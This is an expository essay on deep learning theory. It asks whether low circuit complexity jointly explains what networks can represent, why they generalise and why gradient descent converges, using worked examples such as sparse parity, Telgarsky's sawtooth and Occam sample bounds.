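# Computational complexity, generalisation and convergence in deep networks: do they share a common basis?

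## Three puzzles about deep networks and one proposed answer

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Engineers collect examples of what the function should do, and a computer adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the outputs match the examples. These networks label photographs, predict the shapes of proteins, play Go and write text. They do so much better than older theories of learning gave reason to expect, and researchers still disagree about why.

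Computational complexity theory measures how many elementary steps it takes to solve a problem. Several authors propose what may be called the common-basis claim, that low computational complexity explains why networks can represent the functions they learn, why they predict well on new data, and why training finds those functions at all.

### How a network learns

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A deep network has several layers. The size of a network is its number of trainable weights, which grows quickly. For example, two neighbouring layers of a thousand units each have a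 million weights between them.

The function that the examples come from, and that the network is meant to learn, is the target. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set up the problem in the standard way. An unknown probability distribution produces inputs, the target gives the correct output for each, and the learner sees m such pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ). A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, for instance by the square of the error. The training loss of a network f with weights w is the average score over the examples:

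L(w) = (1/m) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₘ), yₘ) ]

Users of the network care about its average loss on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The generalisation gap is the difference between this loss and the average loss on the training data.

Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the training loss. The computer calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small distance downhill, and repeats. For a network with one weight, f(x) = wx, and one example, x = 2 and y = 6, the squared loss is (2w − 6)² and its slope is 4(2w − 6). Starting from w = 0, the slope is −24, so a step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 2.4. The next slope is −4.8, and w moves to 2.88. The loss has gone from 36 to 1.44 to about 0.06, and w is approaching the right answer, 3. In practice, the computer estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples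 at each step, a variant called stochastic gradient descent.

With one weight, the loss is a simple bowl, so moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. A network with millions of weights and several layers has a more complicated loss surface, which can have dips that are not the lowest point and long flat stretches where the slope gives almost no guidance.

### Three questions

Theorists usually group questions about deep networks under approximation, generalisation and optimisation. Danhofer and colleagues do so, as does Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory that also covers newer topics such as language models and interpretability.

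Approximation concerns what a network can represent. If a target function takes d numbers as input, a table that stores it with ten steps along each input has 10ᵈ entries. With two inputs that is 100 entries. With 100 inputs it is 10¹⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a one-megapixel photograph has about a million inputs. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and it also affects networks with a single hidden layer. Danhofer and colleagues give the number of weights that such a network may need for an error of ε as growing like (1/ε)ᵈ. The puzzle is why networks small enough to fit on ordinary hardware can still represent useful functions of photographs.

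Generalisation is puzzling for a different reason, because the training data alone don't determine the outputs for unseen inputs. Suppose the input is ten bits, giving 1,024 possible inputs, and the training data cover 1,000 of them. Each of the remaining 24 inputs could have the output 0 or 1, so 2²⁴ functions, nearly 17 million, fit every example. On any unseen input, exactly half of these functions output 0 and half output 1, so something besides the data has to narrow the choice. Classical statistical methods narrow it in advance by restricting the learner to a small class of functions. A large network, however, can express an enormous class, including functions that memorise the examples and are useless on other inputs. The puzzle is why training usually doesn't end at one of those.

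The optimisation question is why training reaches a low loss. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, call it "one of the core mysteries of deep learning theory" that gradient-based methods so reliably find good minima on an uneven loss surface. Answering the approximation question does not settle this. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) summarises the distinction as "Existence is not emergence", meaning that a proof that a small network for the target exists does not show whether stochastic gradient descent would find it.

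Researchers use "convergence" in two senses. In the first, training reaches a near-minimal loss in a feasible number of steps. In the second, separately trained networks develop similar internal representations, so that, for example, a simple linear map turns the internal activity of one image classifier into that of another. Below, "convergence" alone has the first sense, and the second is called "representational convergence".

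No agreed theory answers all three questions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one is emerging. They expect it to be a mechanics of the training process, built on solvable simplified models and simple laws for coarse quantities. The common-basis claim starts instead with the kind of function the network is trained to learn.

### Kinds of complexity

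The word "simple" needs pinning down, because several measures of simplicity are in play and they do not always agree.

A Boolean circuit is a wiring diagram of gates. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of one or two bits, and the output of one gate can feed into others. The circuit size of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Consider the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits a and b is 1. A circuit for it is

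(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

which has four gates, the fewest possible. The longest path runs through the inner AND, the NOT and the final AND, so the depth is three.

The same two measures apply when the gates work on ordinary numbers. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) describes depth as the number of sequential stages and size as the total number of operations, and tabulates both for several standard algorithms. A textbook method for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of k points in a road network needs a circuit of size about k³ and depth about k. For the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through k cities, a textbook method needs only slightly more depth, about k log k, but a much larger size, about k²2ᵏ. With 20 cities, ignoring constant factors, that is about 400 million operations, compared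 with 8,000 for the shortest paths between 20 points.

No finite circuit can write down all the digits of a real number such as √2, so for real-valued functions we look for the smallest circuit that gets within a chosen error ε. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) uses this definition, with binary inputs and outputs and the error averaged over the data. A smaller ε generally requires a bigger circuit, and how fast the size grows as ε shrinks is also a measure of how hard the function is.

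Mathematicians have more often used a different property, smoothness, to judge whether a function is easy to approximate. Kratsios and colleagues compare the square-root function with a typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged track of a randomly jostled particle. The two are equally smooth by a standard measure, and in classical theory the estimate for both is a network of about 1/ε² units. Unlike the random path, however, the square root can be computed with a short procedure, and counting operations instead of measuring smoothness lowers its estimate to about 1/ε.

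Description length is the length in bits of a program that computes a function, and the shortest such length is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. A one-line program can check whether a number is even, however long the number is. A table of random outputs for all 20-bit inputs has about a million entries, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the table can reproduce it.

A small circuit always has a fairly short description, because one can list its gates, but a short description does not guarantee a small circuit. A few lines of code can produce the billionth digit of π, but they take a long time to run, and description length ignores running time. According to Jacot, a learner that chooses the smallest circuit that fits the data does roughly as well as one that chooses the shortest program, except on tasks where the program's running time far exceeds its length. He gives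 up the shortest program because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so no training procedure could minimise it exactly.

Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to learn a function to a stated accuracy, regardless of computing time. For example, suppose the target function outputs 1 whenever a number between 0 and 1 exceeds some unknown cut-off. A learner who places the cut-off at the smallest example with output 1 needs about 300 random examples to be 95 per cent sure of an error rate below one per cent.

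An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Adding two n-digit numbers takes roughly n steps, so it can be done in polynomial time. Trying every subset of n items takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial and comes to about 10³⁰ for 100 items. Theorists treat algorithms as feasible if they run in polynomial time and infeasible otherwise. This criterion is crude, because an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps would be hopeless in practice, but it doesn't depend on the details of the computer.

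### The claim in five premises

With these terms in hand, the common-basis claim comes apart into five premises:

1. Practical targets have small circuits.
2. Networks of modest size can express small circuits.
3. Functions with small circuits need few examples.
4. Training prefers the simplest function that fits the examples.
5. Gradient descent reaches that function in feasible time.

Premises 1 and 2 together would answer the approximation question. If recognising a cat breaks down into a manageable number of elementary operations, and if units can stand in for gates, then a network of manageable size can do the task. The second condition looks plausible for individual gates. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) represents AND as a single unit that outputs 1 when the sum of its two input bits reaches 2, and OR as the same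 unit with a threshold of 1.

Generalisation takes more explaining. Premise 3 rests on the fact that there are far fewer small circuits than functions, so a learner that considers only small circuits has fewer candidates to eliminate and can learn from fewer examples. This helps only if the learner confines itself to simple candidates, and nobody explicitly restricts a network to them. Premise 4 is therefore that the network or its training has a simplicity bias, a tendency to produce simpler functions among those that fit. In the ten-bit example above, this bias would have to pick one function out of 17 million.

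Premise 5, which is about convergence, requires more than a low training loss, because a network that memorised the examples would also have one. For the three facts to have one explanation, gradient descent has to find the simple function without searching through all possible circuits.

Tomaso Poggio of MIT and his colleagues argue for a version that starts from the functions a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. They derive that each such function breaks into a modest number of pieces that each depend on only a few variables, a property they call compositional sparsity. Danhofer and colleagues, including Poggio, write that compositional sparsity accounts well for approximation, but that the theory of generalisation and optimisation needs strengthening, and that whether stochastic gradient descent can discover the pieces unaided is an open question. A few months later, in a paper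 whose byline also lists the language model GPT-5, Poggio presented the same property as an explanation of all three puzzles and described training as a search over a small space of sparse structures.

Arthur Jacot, a mathematician at New York University, measures complexity by the size of the circuit needed to compute a function to within a stated error. He holds that deep networks carry out a "computational Occam's razor", finding the simplest algorithm that fits the data, and supports this with a theorem relating circuit size to a measure of the size of a network's weights. His version centres on premise 4. Premise 5 would need a proof that gradient descent reaches the minimum, which he lists as a goal for future work.

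In the version proposed by Zach Furman, of the University of Melbourne, training amounts to a tractable search for short programs built from simple parts, which approximates an ideal learner that weights every program by its description length.

The three versions share an outline but differ in what "simple" means. Polynomial time describes how the work grows as inputs get longer, so it doesn't measure the complexity of a single function of fixed size. Circuit size does, by counting every operation. Description length measures the length of the program, regardless of how long it runs. The digits of π, for example, have a short description but take many operations to compute. Evidence that training favours short descriptions therefore doesn't necessarily show that it favours small circuits, and a theorem about polynomial-time targets may not help predict which of two polynomial-time functions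 a network will learn.

### Sparse parity

Parity functions are a common test case in this literature. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. In sparse parity, only k of the n input bits affect the output, and the learner does not know which k.

Take n = 3 and k = 2, and let the hidden bits be the first and the third.

| Input | First and third bits | How many are 1 | Output |
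|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

Changing the middle bit never changes the output (100 and 110 both give 1), while changing either of the other bits always does. However, no single bit helps predict the output. Among the four inputs whose first bit is 1, the outputs are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the outputs for the four whose first bit is 0 are also evenly split. The same is true of the third bit and the irrelevant middle bit, so looking at one bit at a time can't show which bits matter. The pattern appears only when the first and third bits are considered together, and those two bits completely determine the output.

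By most of the measures above, sparse parity is very simple. The four-gate circuit for "exactly one of two bits" computes the parity of two bits, and chaining k − 1 copies of it gives the parity of k bits, so 4(k − 1) gates are enough. The function can be described by naming the hidden bits. With n = 1,000 and k = 3, there are about 166 million possible choices, so 28 bits are enough to specify one. Few examples are needed to identify the right choice. Any wrong choice agrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example has an even chance of ruling it out. After 40 examples, the chance that any of the 166 million wrong choices still fits them all is less than one in 6,000.

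Finding the surviving candidate is a separate problem. A computer can easily test 166 million candidates one by one, but with k = 10 there are more than 10²³, even though roughly 90 examples would still identify the right one. Gradient descent follows slopes instead of testing each candidate, and the even splits in the table are a first hint of why it might find little slope to follow. Furman and colleagues use the harder form of parity, where the hidden set can be of any size, because a network whose size grows only in proportion to n can express it perfectly, yet gradient descent cannot learn it efficiently. Any explanation of why training works has to account for that failure.

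## What small networks can compute

Gradient descent can only find a function that the network can express, so premises 1 and 2 come first. Premise 2, that networks of modest size can express small circuits, is a theorem with a fairly simple proof. Premise 1, that practical targets have small circuits, is harder to test.

### Universal approximation and its price

The best-known result about what networks can represent is the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error ε, some network with a single hidden layer stays within ε of the function everywhere in the region. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) add in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* that the nonlinearity in the network's units must be continuous and must not be a polynomial.

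With one input x, a unit of the form max(0, wx + b), known as a ReLU, is flat on one side of a point and sloped on the other. A sum of N such units has a graph made of straight segments with at most N bends. With enough bends, the graph can closely follow any continuous curve.

The theorem does not limit how many units a network may need. Suppose we know only that the target takes d inputs between −1 and 1 and that its slope never exceeds 1. A bump of height ε must then be about ε wide, because the function has to rise and fall again. About (1/ε)ᵈ such bumps fit side by side in the region, and the target could have any combination of them. A network accurate to better than ε has to get every bump right, which takes roughly one parameter per bump. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about ten billion parameters.

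Smoother targets need fewer parameters. If the partial derivatives up to order m are continuous and bounded by 1, a bump of height ε must be about ε^(1/m) wide, so only about (1/ε)^(d/m) of them fit. Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved a lower bound that makes this kind of argument rigorous. As Poggio and colleagues explain, the bound implies that arbitrary functions of this smoothness require on the order of (1/ε)^(d/m) parameters under any approximation method whose parameters, roughly speaking, change continuously with the target. Kratsios and colleagues point out that very deep networks can beat some classical bounds by storing many bits in each weight, but the exponent in the resulting estimates still grows with the number of inputs.

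Universal approximation guarantees that a suitable network exists, but it may be too large for any computer to hold. If small networks can represent useful functions of photographs, those functions must have some property that arbitrary smooth functions lack.

### From program to circuit to network

One property that may characterise the functions small networks can compute is that a reasonably fast program can compute them. Theorists usually model a program as a Turing machine, a device with a finite set of internal states and a head that moves along a tape divided into cells. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. That symbol and the machine's current state determine which symbol it writes, which state it enters next and whether the head moves one cell left or right.

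Suppose the machine halts within T steps. The head stays within T cells of where it started, so the whole computation fits in a table with about T rows, one for each step, and about 2T columns, one for each cell. Each entry records the symbol in the cell, whether the head is there, and if so the state of the machine. Each entry depends only on three entries in the row above, those for the same cell and its two neighbours, because the head moves at most one cell per step. The rule is the same for every entry and has a fixed number of possible inputs, so a small fixed circuit computes it. One copy of that circuit per entry gives a circuit for the whole computation, with a constant times T² gates. Danhofer and colleagues use a smaller construction, with about T log T gates. In both cases, if T is polynomial in the length of the input, so is the size of the circuit.

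A tree of k − 1 two-input gates can replace a gate with k inputs. For example, eleven two-input ANDs arranged in four levels compute a twelve-input AND.

The next step turns gates into units. A threshold unit, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise, can act as AND or OR, as described earlier. It acts as NOT with a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0. (Poggio prints a threshold of 1, with which the unit would never switch on.) Modern networks mostly use ReLUs, which have no sharp threshold, but Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, get the same effect with two of them. Let z be the weighted sum minus the threshold, with all weights whole numbers. Then

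max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z)

equals 1 when z is 0 or more, and 0 when z is −1 or less. For AND, z = x + y − 2. Inputs of 1 and 1 give z = 0 and an output of 1 − 0 = 1, while inputs of 1 and 0 give z = −1 and an output of 0 − 0 = 0.

A circuit with s gates therefore becomes a network with 2s units. Each unit receives at most two bits, and each bit is the difference of two earlier units, so a unit has at most four input weights and a constant. This gives at most 10s nonzero weights in total, not counting those of units that only pass a bit on to a later layer.

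Poggio handles real-valued targets by fixing a precision. The network receives each input as n bits and produces the output to a chosen number of bits, about ten for an error of 0.001. If the slope of the target is at most K, rounding the inputs adds an error of at most K/2ⁿ. Rounding adds no error for digital photographs, since they already consist of bits.

Premise 2 is therefore true, and small networks can also be converted into small circuits. A threshold unit adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a number, and ordinary circuits can do both with polynomially many gates. So when weights have limited precision, a function has a small network exactly when it has a small circuit, up to a polynomial factor in size. This may not hold for weights of unlimited precision. Sigmoid units, for example, use a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a sharp threshold. According to *New Gate,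 Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), it is unclear whether polynomial-size circuits can simulate networks of these units if the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, which no physical computer stores.

A network of polynomial size can still be very large. A computation that takes a Turing machine a billion steps becomes a circuit of about 30 billion gates, which the recipe above turns into a network with up to 300 billion weights.

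### Functions made of small pieces

Danhofer and colleagues define a function of d inputs as compositionally sparse if it can be built from a number of pieces that is at most polynomial in d, each depending on at most c variables, where c is a small constant. For example,

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅( h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₆( h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈) ) )

has eight inputs but consists of seven pieces with two inputs each. They prove that every function computable in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, and the proof is the construction above. The gates are the pieces, and c is 2.

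In a network that copies this structure, the curse of dimensionality applies to each piece separately. Poggio and colleagues analyse binary trees like the one above, with d inputs and d − 1 pieces. Approximating a piece with two inputs takes about (1/ε)^(2/m) units, so the whole tree takes about (d − 1)(1/ε)^(2/m). For m = 1, Danhofer and colleagues round this to dε⁻² and compare it with ε⁻ᵈ for a network with one hidden layer. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, these estimates are 1,000 and ten billion units.

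The advantage depends heavily on smoothness. Ignoring constant factors, the unrounded formulas give these sizes for ten inputs and an error of 0.1:

| Bounded derivatives up to order m | Arbitrary smooth function | Binary tree of smooth pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 90 |
| 5 | 100 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |

In the last row the advantage has gone, because a function of ten variables with that many bounded derivatives is easy to approximate anyway.

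The theorem for trees assumes that every piece of the target has continuous, bounded partial derivatives up to order m, and that the nonlinearity in the units is infinitely differentiable and not a polynomial. (A version for ReLUs only needs a bound on the slope of the target.) The network's wiring must also contain the target's tree, which is a strong requirement because in practice nobody knows the tree.

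Errors also build up from piece to piece. For a chain of L pieces, each with slope at most K and approximated to within ε, Poggio bounds the total error by L × K^(L−1) × ε. For ten pieces, this bound is 10ε if K = 1 but 5,120ε if K = 2. The good rates are therefore most informative for trees with few levels and gently sloping pieces. A circuit derived from a Turing machine can have thousands of levels, but its pieces are gates that handle bits exactly, so no error builds up.

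### Network size follows the algorithm

These rates still treat each piece as an arbitrary smooth function. Kratsios and colleagues count operations instead. They prove that if a circuit of standard operations, such as addition, multiplication, division, roots and maximum, computes the target to within ε, then a network can compute it to within 2ε. They also bound the network's depth, width and number of nonzero weights in terms of the circuit.

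Their main example is the shortest-paths problem described earlier, here for k towns. The input is the lengths of the k(k − 1)/2 roads, and the output is the shortest distance between every two towns. The textbook method goes through the towns one at a time. For each town j, and each pair of towns a and b, it checks whether going through j is shorter than the best route so far:

D(a, b) ← min( D(a, b), D(a, j) + D(j, b) )

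Each update takes one minimum and at most two additions. A ReLU network can compute the minimum exactly, because min(p, q) = p − max(0, p − q).

In the classical theory, the target for 20 towns is just a function of 190 inputs with a slope of at most 1. The estimated network size for k towns and error ε is (1/ε)^(ck²), for some constant c, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the estimate for 20 towns by 10^(400c). When Kratsios and colleagues translate the textbook method into a network, its size grows only like log(1/ε) for a fixed number of towns, so the same improvement in accuracy roughly doubles the size.

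Such an estimate is only as good as the best known algorithm. For years theorists relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which assumes that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be made true takes time exponential in n. OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted it, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem therefore has smaller circuits, and smaller networks, than most theorists thought possible.

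Kratsios and colleagues conclude from their theorem that almost any architecture can emulate algorithms in this way, as long as it contains an operation that isn't just a weighted sum plus a constant. They argue that representational power therefore can't explain why some architectures work better than others, and suggest comparing architectures by their built-in biases and how well they train.

### What depth adds

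The gap between ten billion and 1,000 mostly reflects the difference between two classes of function, rather than between shallow and deep networks. Ten billion is the number required for the worst smooth function of ten variables, whatever the method, and 1,000 is the number required for a function with a tree structure. Showing that depth itself matters requires a particular function that a small deep network can compute and a small shallow one cannot.

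Matus Telgarsky found a simple example in 2016. Start with a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLUs produce it:

t(x) = 2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − ½)

Applying t twice gives two tents side by side, because t(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and again as x goes from ½ to 1. Each extra layer applies t once more and doubles the number of tents, so ten layers with two units each give a sawtooth with 1,024 straight segments. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so the network needs at least 1,023 units to compute the same function.

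Krishnan and Mossel state the general theorem that, for every k, a constant-width network with about k³ layers can compute a sawtooth function that a network with about k layers needs on the order of 2ᵏ units even to approximate.

The sawtooth can also compute parity with few units. The ten-layer sawtooth equals 0 at 0, 1 at 1/1,024, 0 at 2/1,024, and so on, so a network can find the parity of 1,024 bits by adding them up, dividing by 1,024 and applying t ten times. This takes 20 units, although the units in the first layer need a weight for every bit. For sigmoid units with moderate weights, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* proves that computing the parity of n bits takes nearly n² connections with two layers but only a constant times n with three.

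### Why stronger lower bounds are hard to prove

Telgarsky's function takes a real number and oscillates exponentially many times, which one would not expect of a practical target. It would be more informative to have a function from bit strings to a single bit that no polynomial-width network of any fixed depth can compute.

Krishnan and Mossel show why nobody has produced an explicit function that no polynomial-size ReLU network of any fixed depth can compute. Two ReLUs can imitate a threshold gate, so a ReLU network can copy a threshold circuit, which is built from such gates, at twice the depth. Such a function would therefore have no polynomial-size threshold circuit of any fixed depth either, and proving that for an explicit function is a long-standing open problem in circuit complexity. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir, cited in *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural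 Networks*, linked bounds on Boolean functions to approximation, where a network only has to be close to a real-valued target on average.

Complexity theorists also know why the usual proof methods fail. A typical lower-bound proof finds a property that a sizeable fraction of all functions have, that no function with a small circuit has, and that can be checked quickly from a table of the function's outputs. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that such a property could be used to distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, small threshold circuits can compute pseudorandom functions that no feasible test can distinguish from random ones. A successful proof therefore has to avoid such properties, an obstacle known as the natural proofs barrier.

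Krishnan and Mossel get around it by requiring exact real outputs. Their function assigns a prime number to each input bit and multiplies together the square roots of the primes whose bits are 1, so the input 101 gives √2 × √5. A narrow network with n + 1 layers can compute this one bit at a time. A network with d layers of w units has about wᵈ paths from input to output, and every output is a sum of products of weights along some of those paths. None of the 2ⁿ possible outputs is a combination of the others with rational coefficients, so the network needs at least about 2ⁿ paths. With 100 bits and ten layers, each layer needs roughly 1,000 units. However, the result relies on infinite precision. Krishnan and Mossel also show that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute the output to any desired number of digits.

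Several lower bounds improved in 2026, but not by enough to remove this obstacle. In October, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gave the record lower bound for an explicit function on general circuits of two-input gates as 3.1n gates, with a recent preprint reporting 3.5n. Almost all functions of n bits need exponentially many gates. By November, Zhou (2026) had reported a superlinear bound, one that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*. Zhou credits the bound to Weis and extends it to versions of the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. A superlinear bound can still be small, since n log n is only about 20 million gates for a million-bit input.

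*Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised the lower bound on the number of gates needed in a two-layer threshold circuit from less than n² to almost n^2.5. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) proved that such circuits need almost n³ connections. Both results are for functions in the class Eᴺᴾ, which allows exponential computing time and immediate answers to problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even for functions in this class, nobody has proved that two-layer threshold circuits need more than polynomially many gates.

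The largest advance concerned circuits that only add and multiply. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture implies that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent, a certain polynomial in the entries of an n × n matrix. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. The bound does not carry over to neural networks, because these circuits must produce the polynomial as a formal expression, while a Boolean circuit or a ReLU network only has to output the right values on its actual inputs and can also compare numbers. The method may be more useful than the bound, because both proofs end with diagonalisation, a technique that Aaronson thinks should escape the natural proofs barrier.

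### A property shared by every efficient computation

Every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, so compositional sparsity cannot explain why networks learn some functions and not others. For example, parity over an unknown set of bits is compositionally sparse, but gradient descent fails to learn it.

Danhofer and colleagues concede that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they write, some functions with small circuits are infeasible to learn from examples by any method. They reply that the worst case need not be typical, and that many narrower classes are learnable. For instance, a standard optimisation method can learn a polynomial in n Boolean variables with only s terms from on the order of s²n examples. They add that the architecture,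 or training data that include intermediate steps, can supply structure that inputs and outputs alone do not reveal.

This is reasonable, but it means compositional sparsity explains much less. If a target is learnable because it has few terms or because the architecture happens to match it, that narrower property explains the success. Compositional sparsity excludes only functions that no computer could evaluate efficiently.

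Compositional sparsity, like polynomial time, cannot measure the complexity of a single function of fixed size. Any classifier for one-megapixel photographs meets the definition for some polynomial. Premise 1 is therefore informative about such a function only if it includes a specific number of gates.

Very few functions of 20 bits can be computed by circuits with at most 10,000 gates. Each gate can be described with 2 bits for its type and 14 bits for the source of each of its two inputs, so 300,000 bits are enough to describe the whole circuit. There are therefore at most about 2^300,000 such circuits, compared with 2^1,048,576 functions, so fewer than one function in 2^700,000 has a circuit this small.

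### Do natural tasks have small circuits?

The most direct evidence comes from trained networks. A network that labels photographs with an error of five per cent is a kind of circuit, so its size is an upper limit on the circuit size the task requires at that level of error. This more or less settles premise 1 for tasks where networks already succeed. But it is a poor explanation of their success, because it infers that a small circuit exists from the same success the circuit was supposed to explain.

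Independent evidence would have to come from the structure of the tasks. Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. In both networks, each unit in the first four layers received input only from a small patch of the layer below. One network used the same weights at every position, as image networks normally do, and the other had separate weights for each position. Both clearly outperformed networks of two and five layers in which every unit was connected to the whole layer below. This fits the idea that recognising an image breaks down into local pieces, but the test used only one small data set and did not estimate how many pieces the task needs.

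For language, Danhofer and colleagues argue that each word in a text depends on only a few earlier ones. They also cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model formed an internal representation of Texas before producing "Austin". This is an example of one trained network computing an answer through an intermediate step, but it provides little evidence about the smallest circuit that could do the task.

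Another possible reason small networks can represent useful targets is that data such as natural photographs lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. The d in (1/ε)ᵈ would then be the dimension of the surface, and a network could be small even if the target had no particular structure on that surface. Danhofer and colleagues accept that this could explain approximation if true, but they doubt that real data fit this description closely enough, and point out that a network would still have to learn the map from pixels to positions on the surface.

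A natural task that provably has no small circuit would be the most decisive evidence against premise 1. Nobody has found one, and until 2026 the proven lower bounds on the size of general circuits for explicit functions did not exceed fixed multiples of the input length n.

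## How complexity limits the number of examples needed

Premise 3, that functions with small circuits need few examples, is a theorem with a short proof. It leaves open how few examples are enough and whether it applies to the networks people train.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite list H of candidate functions that is fixed before it sees any data and includes the target. Call a candidate bad if its error rate on new inputs is more than ε. A bad candidate gives the right output on a random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets m independent examples right is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). For ε = 5 per cent and m = 100, that chance is less than one per cent.

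A long list gives bad candidates many chances to be lucky. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The chance that any bad candidate fits all the examples is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm), where |H| is the length of the list. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for m gives

m = ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

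With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every candidate fitting all of them has an error rate of at most ε. Theorists call this an Occam bound because ln|H| is proportional to the number of bits needed to specify a candidate. The bound holds for any distribution of inputs, as long as the examples and the new inputs come from the same distribution.

The earlier calculation for sparse parity used the same argument, but few examples were enough there because every wrong candidate gave the wrong answer on half of the inputs. It takes more examples to rule out a candidate that is wrong on only slightly more than five per cent of inputs.

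To apply the bound to circuits, we need to know how many there are. Jacot counts at most (3T²)ᵀ circuits with T gates, since each gate has one of three types and takes its inputs from at most two of the T gates. For T = 1,000, picking out one circuit takes about 21,500 bits, and ln|H| is about 14,900. Dividing by ε = 0.05 gives about 300,000 examples. Requiring 95 per cent confidence adds only 60 of these.

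Jacot's count has no separate term for the input bits, which can also feed into gates. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 24,576 bits (32 × 32 pixels, each with three eight-bit colour values), and including them raises the requirement for 1,000 gates to about 430,000 examples. Having no restriction is still far worse, because if the list contains every function of just 20 bits, the formula gives 14.5 million examples, about 14 times the number of possible inputs.

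The number of examples needed therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of gates, and in this sense premise 3 is true. But the bound guarantees an error of five per cent from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs only if the circuit has fewer than 120 gates. Such a circuit can read at most 240 of the 24,576 bits in each photograph, so it probably couldn't tell cats from dogs.

The requirement is even higher if no candidate fits the data perfectly. The learner then needs the training error of every candidate to be close to its true error, and Zhao derives a bound on the difference of

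√( ( ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ) ) / 2m )

For Jacot's count of circuits with 1,000 gates, keeping the difference below five percentage points takes about three million examples.

### Counting weights instead of gates

A network whose weights can be any real numbers can express infinitely many functions, so ln|H| is infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis got around this by counting the different ways a class of functions can label a finite set of inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

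For example, functions that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it can give a single point either label. But with two points, no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger, so the VC dimension of these functions is 1. For straight lines that divide a plane, the VC dimension is 3.

A class with VC dimension k can label m points in at most (em/k)ᵏ ways when m > k. With k = 10 and m = 1,000, this is about 10²⁴, compared with 10³⁰¹ possible labellings. One can then apply a version of the union bound to labellings instead of functions. If some function in the class fits perfectly, the number of examples needed is of the order of (k ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

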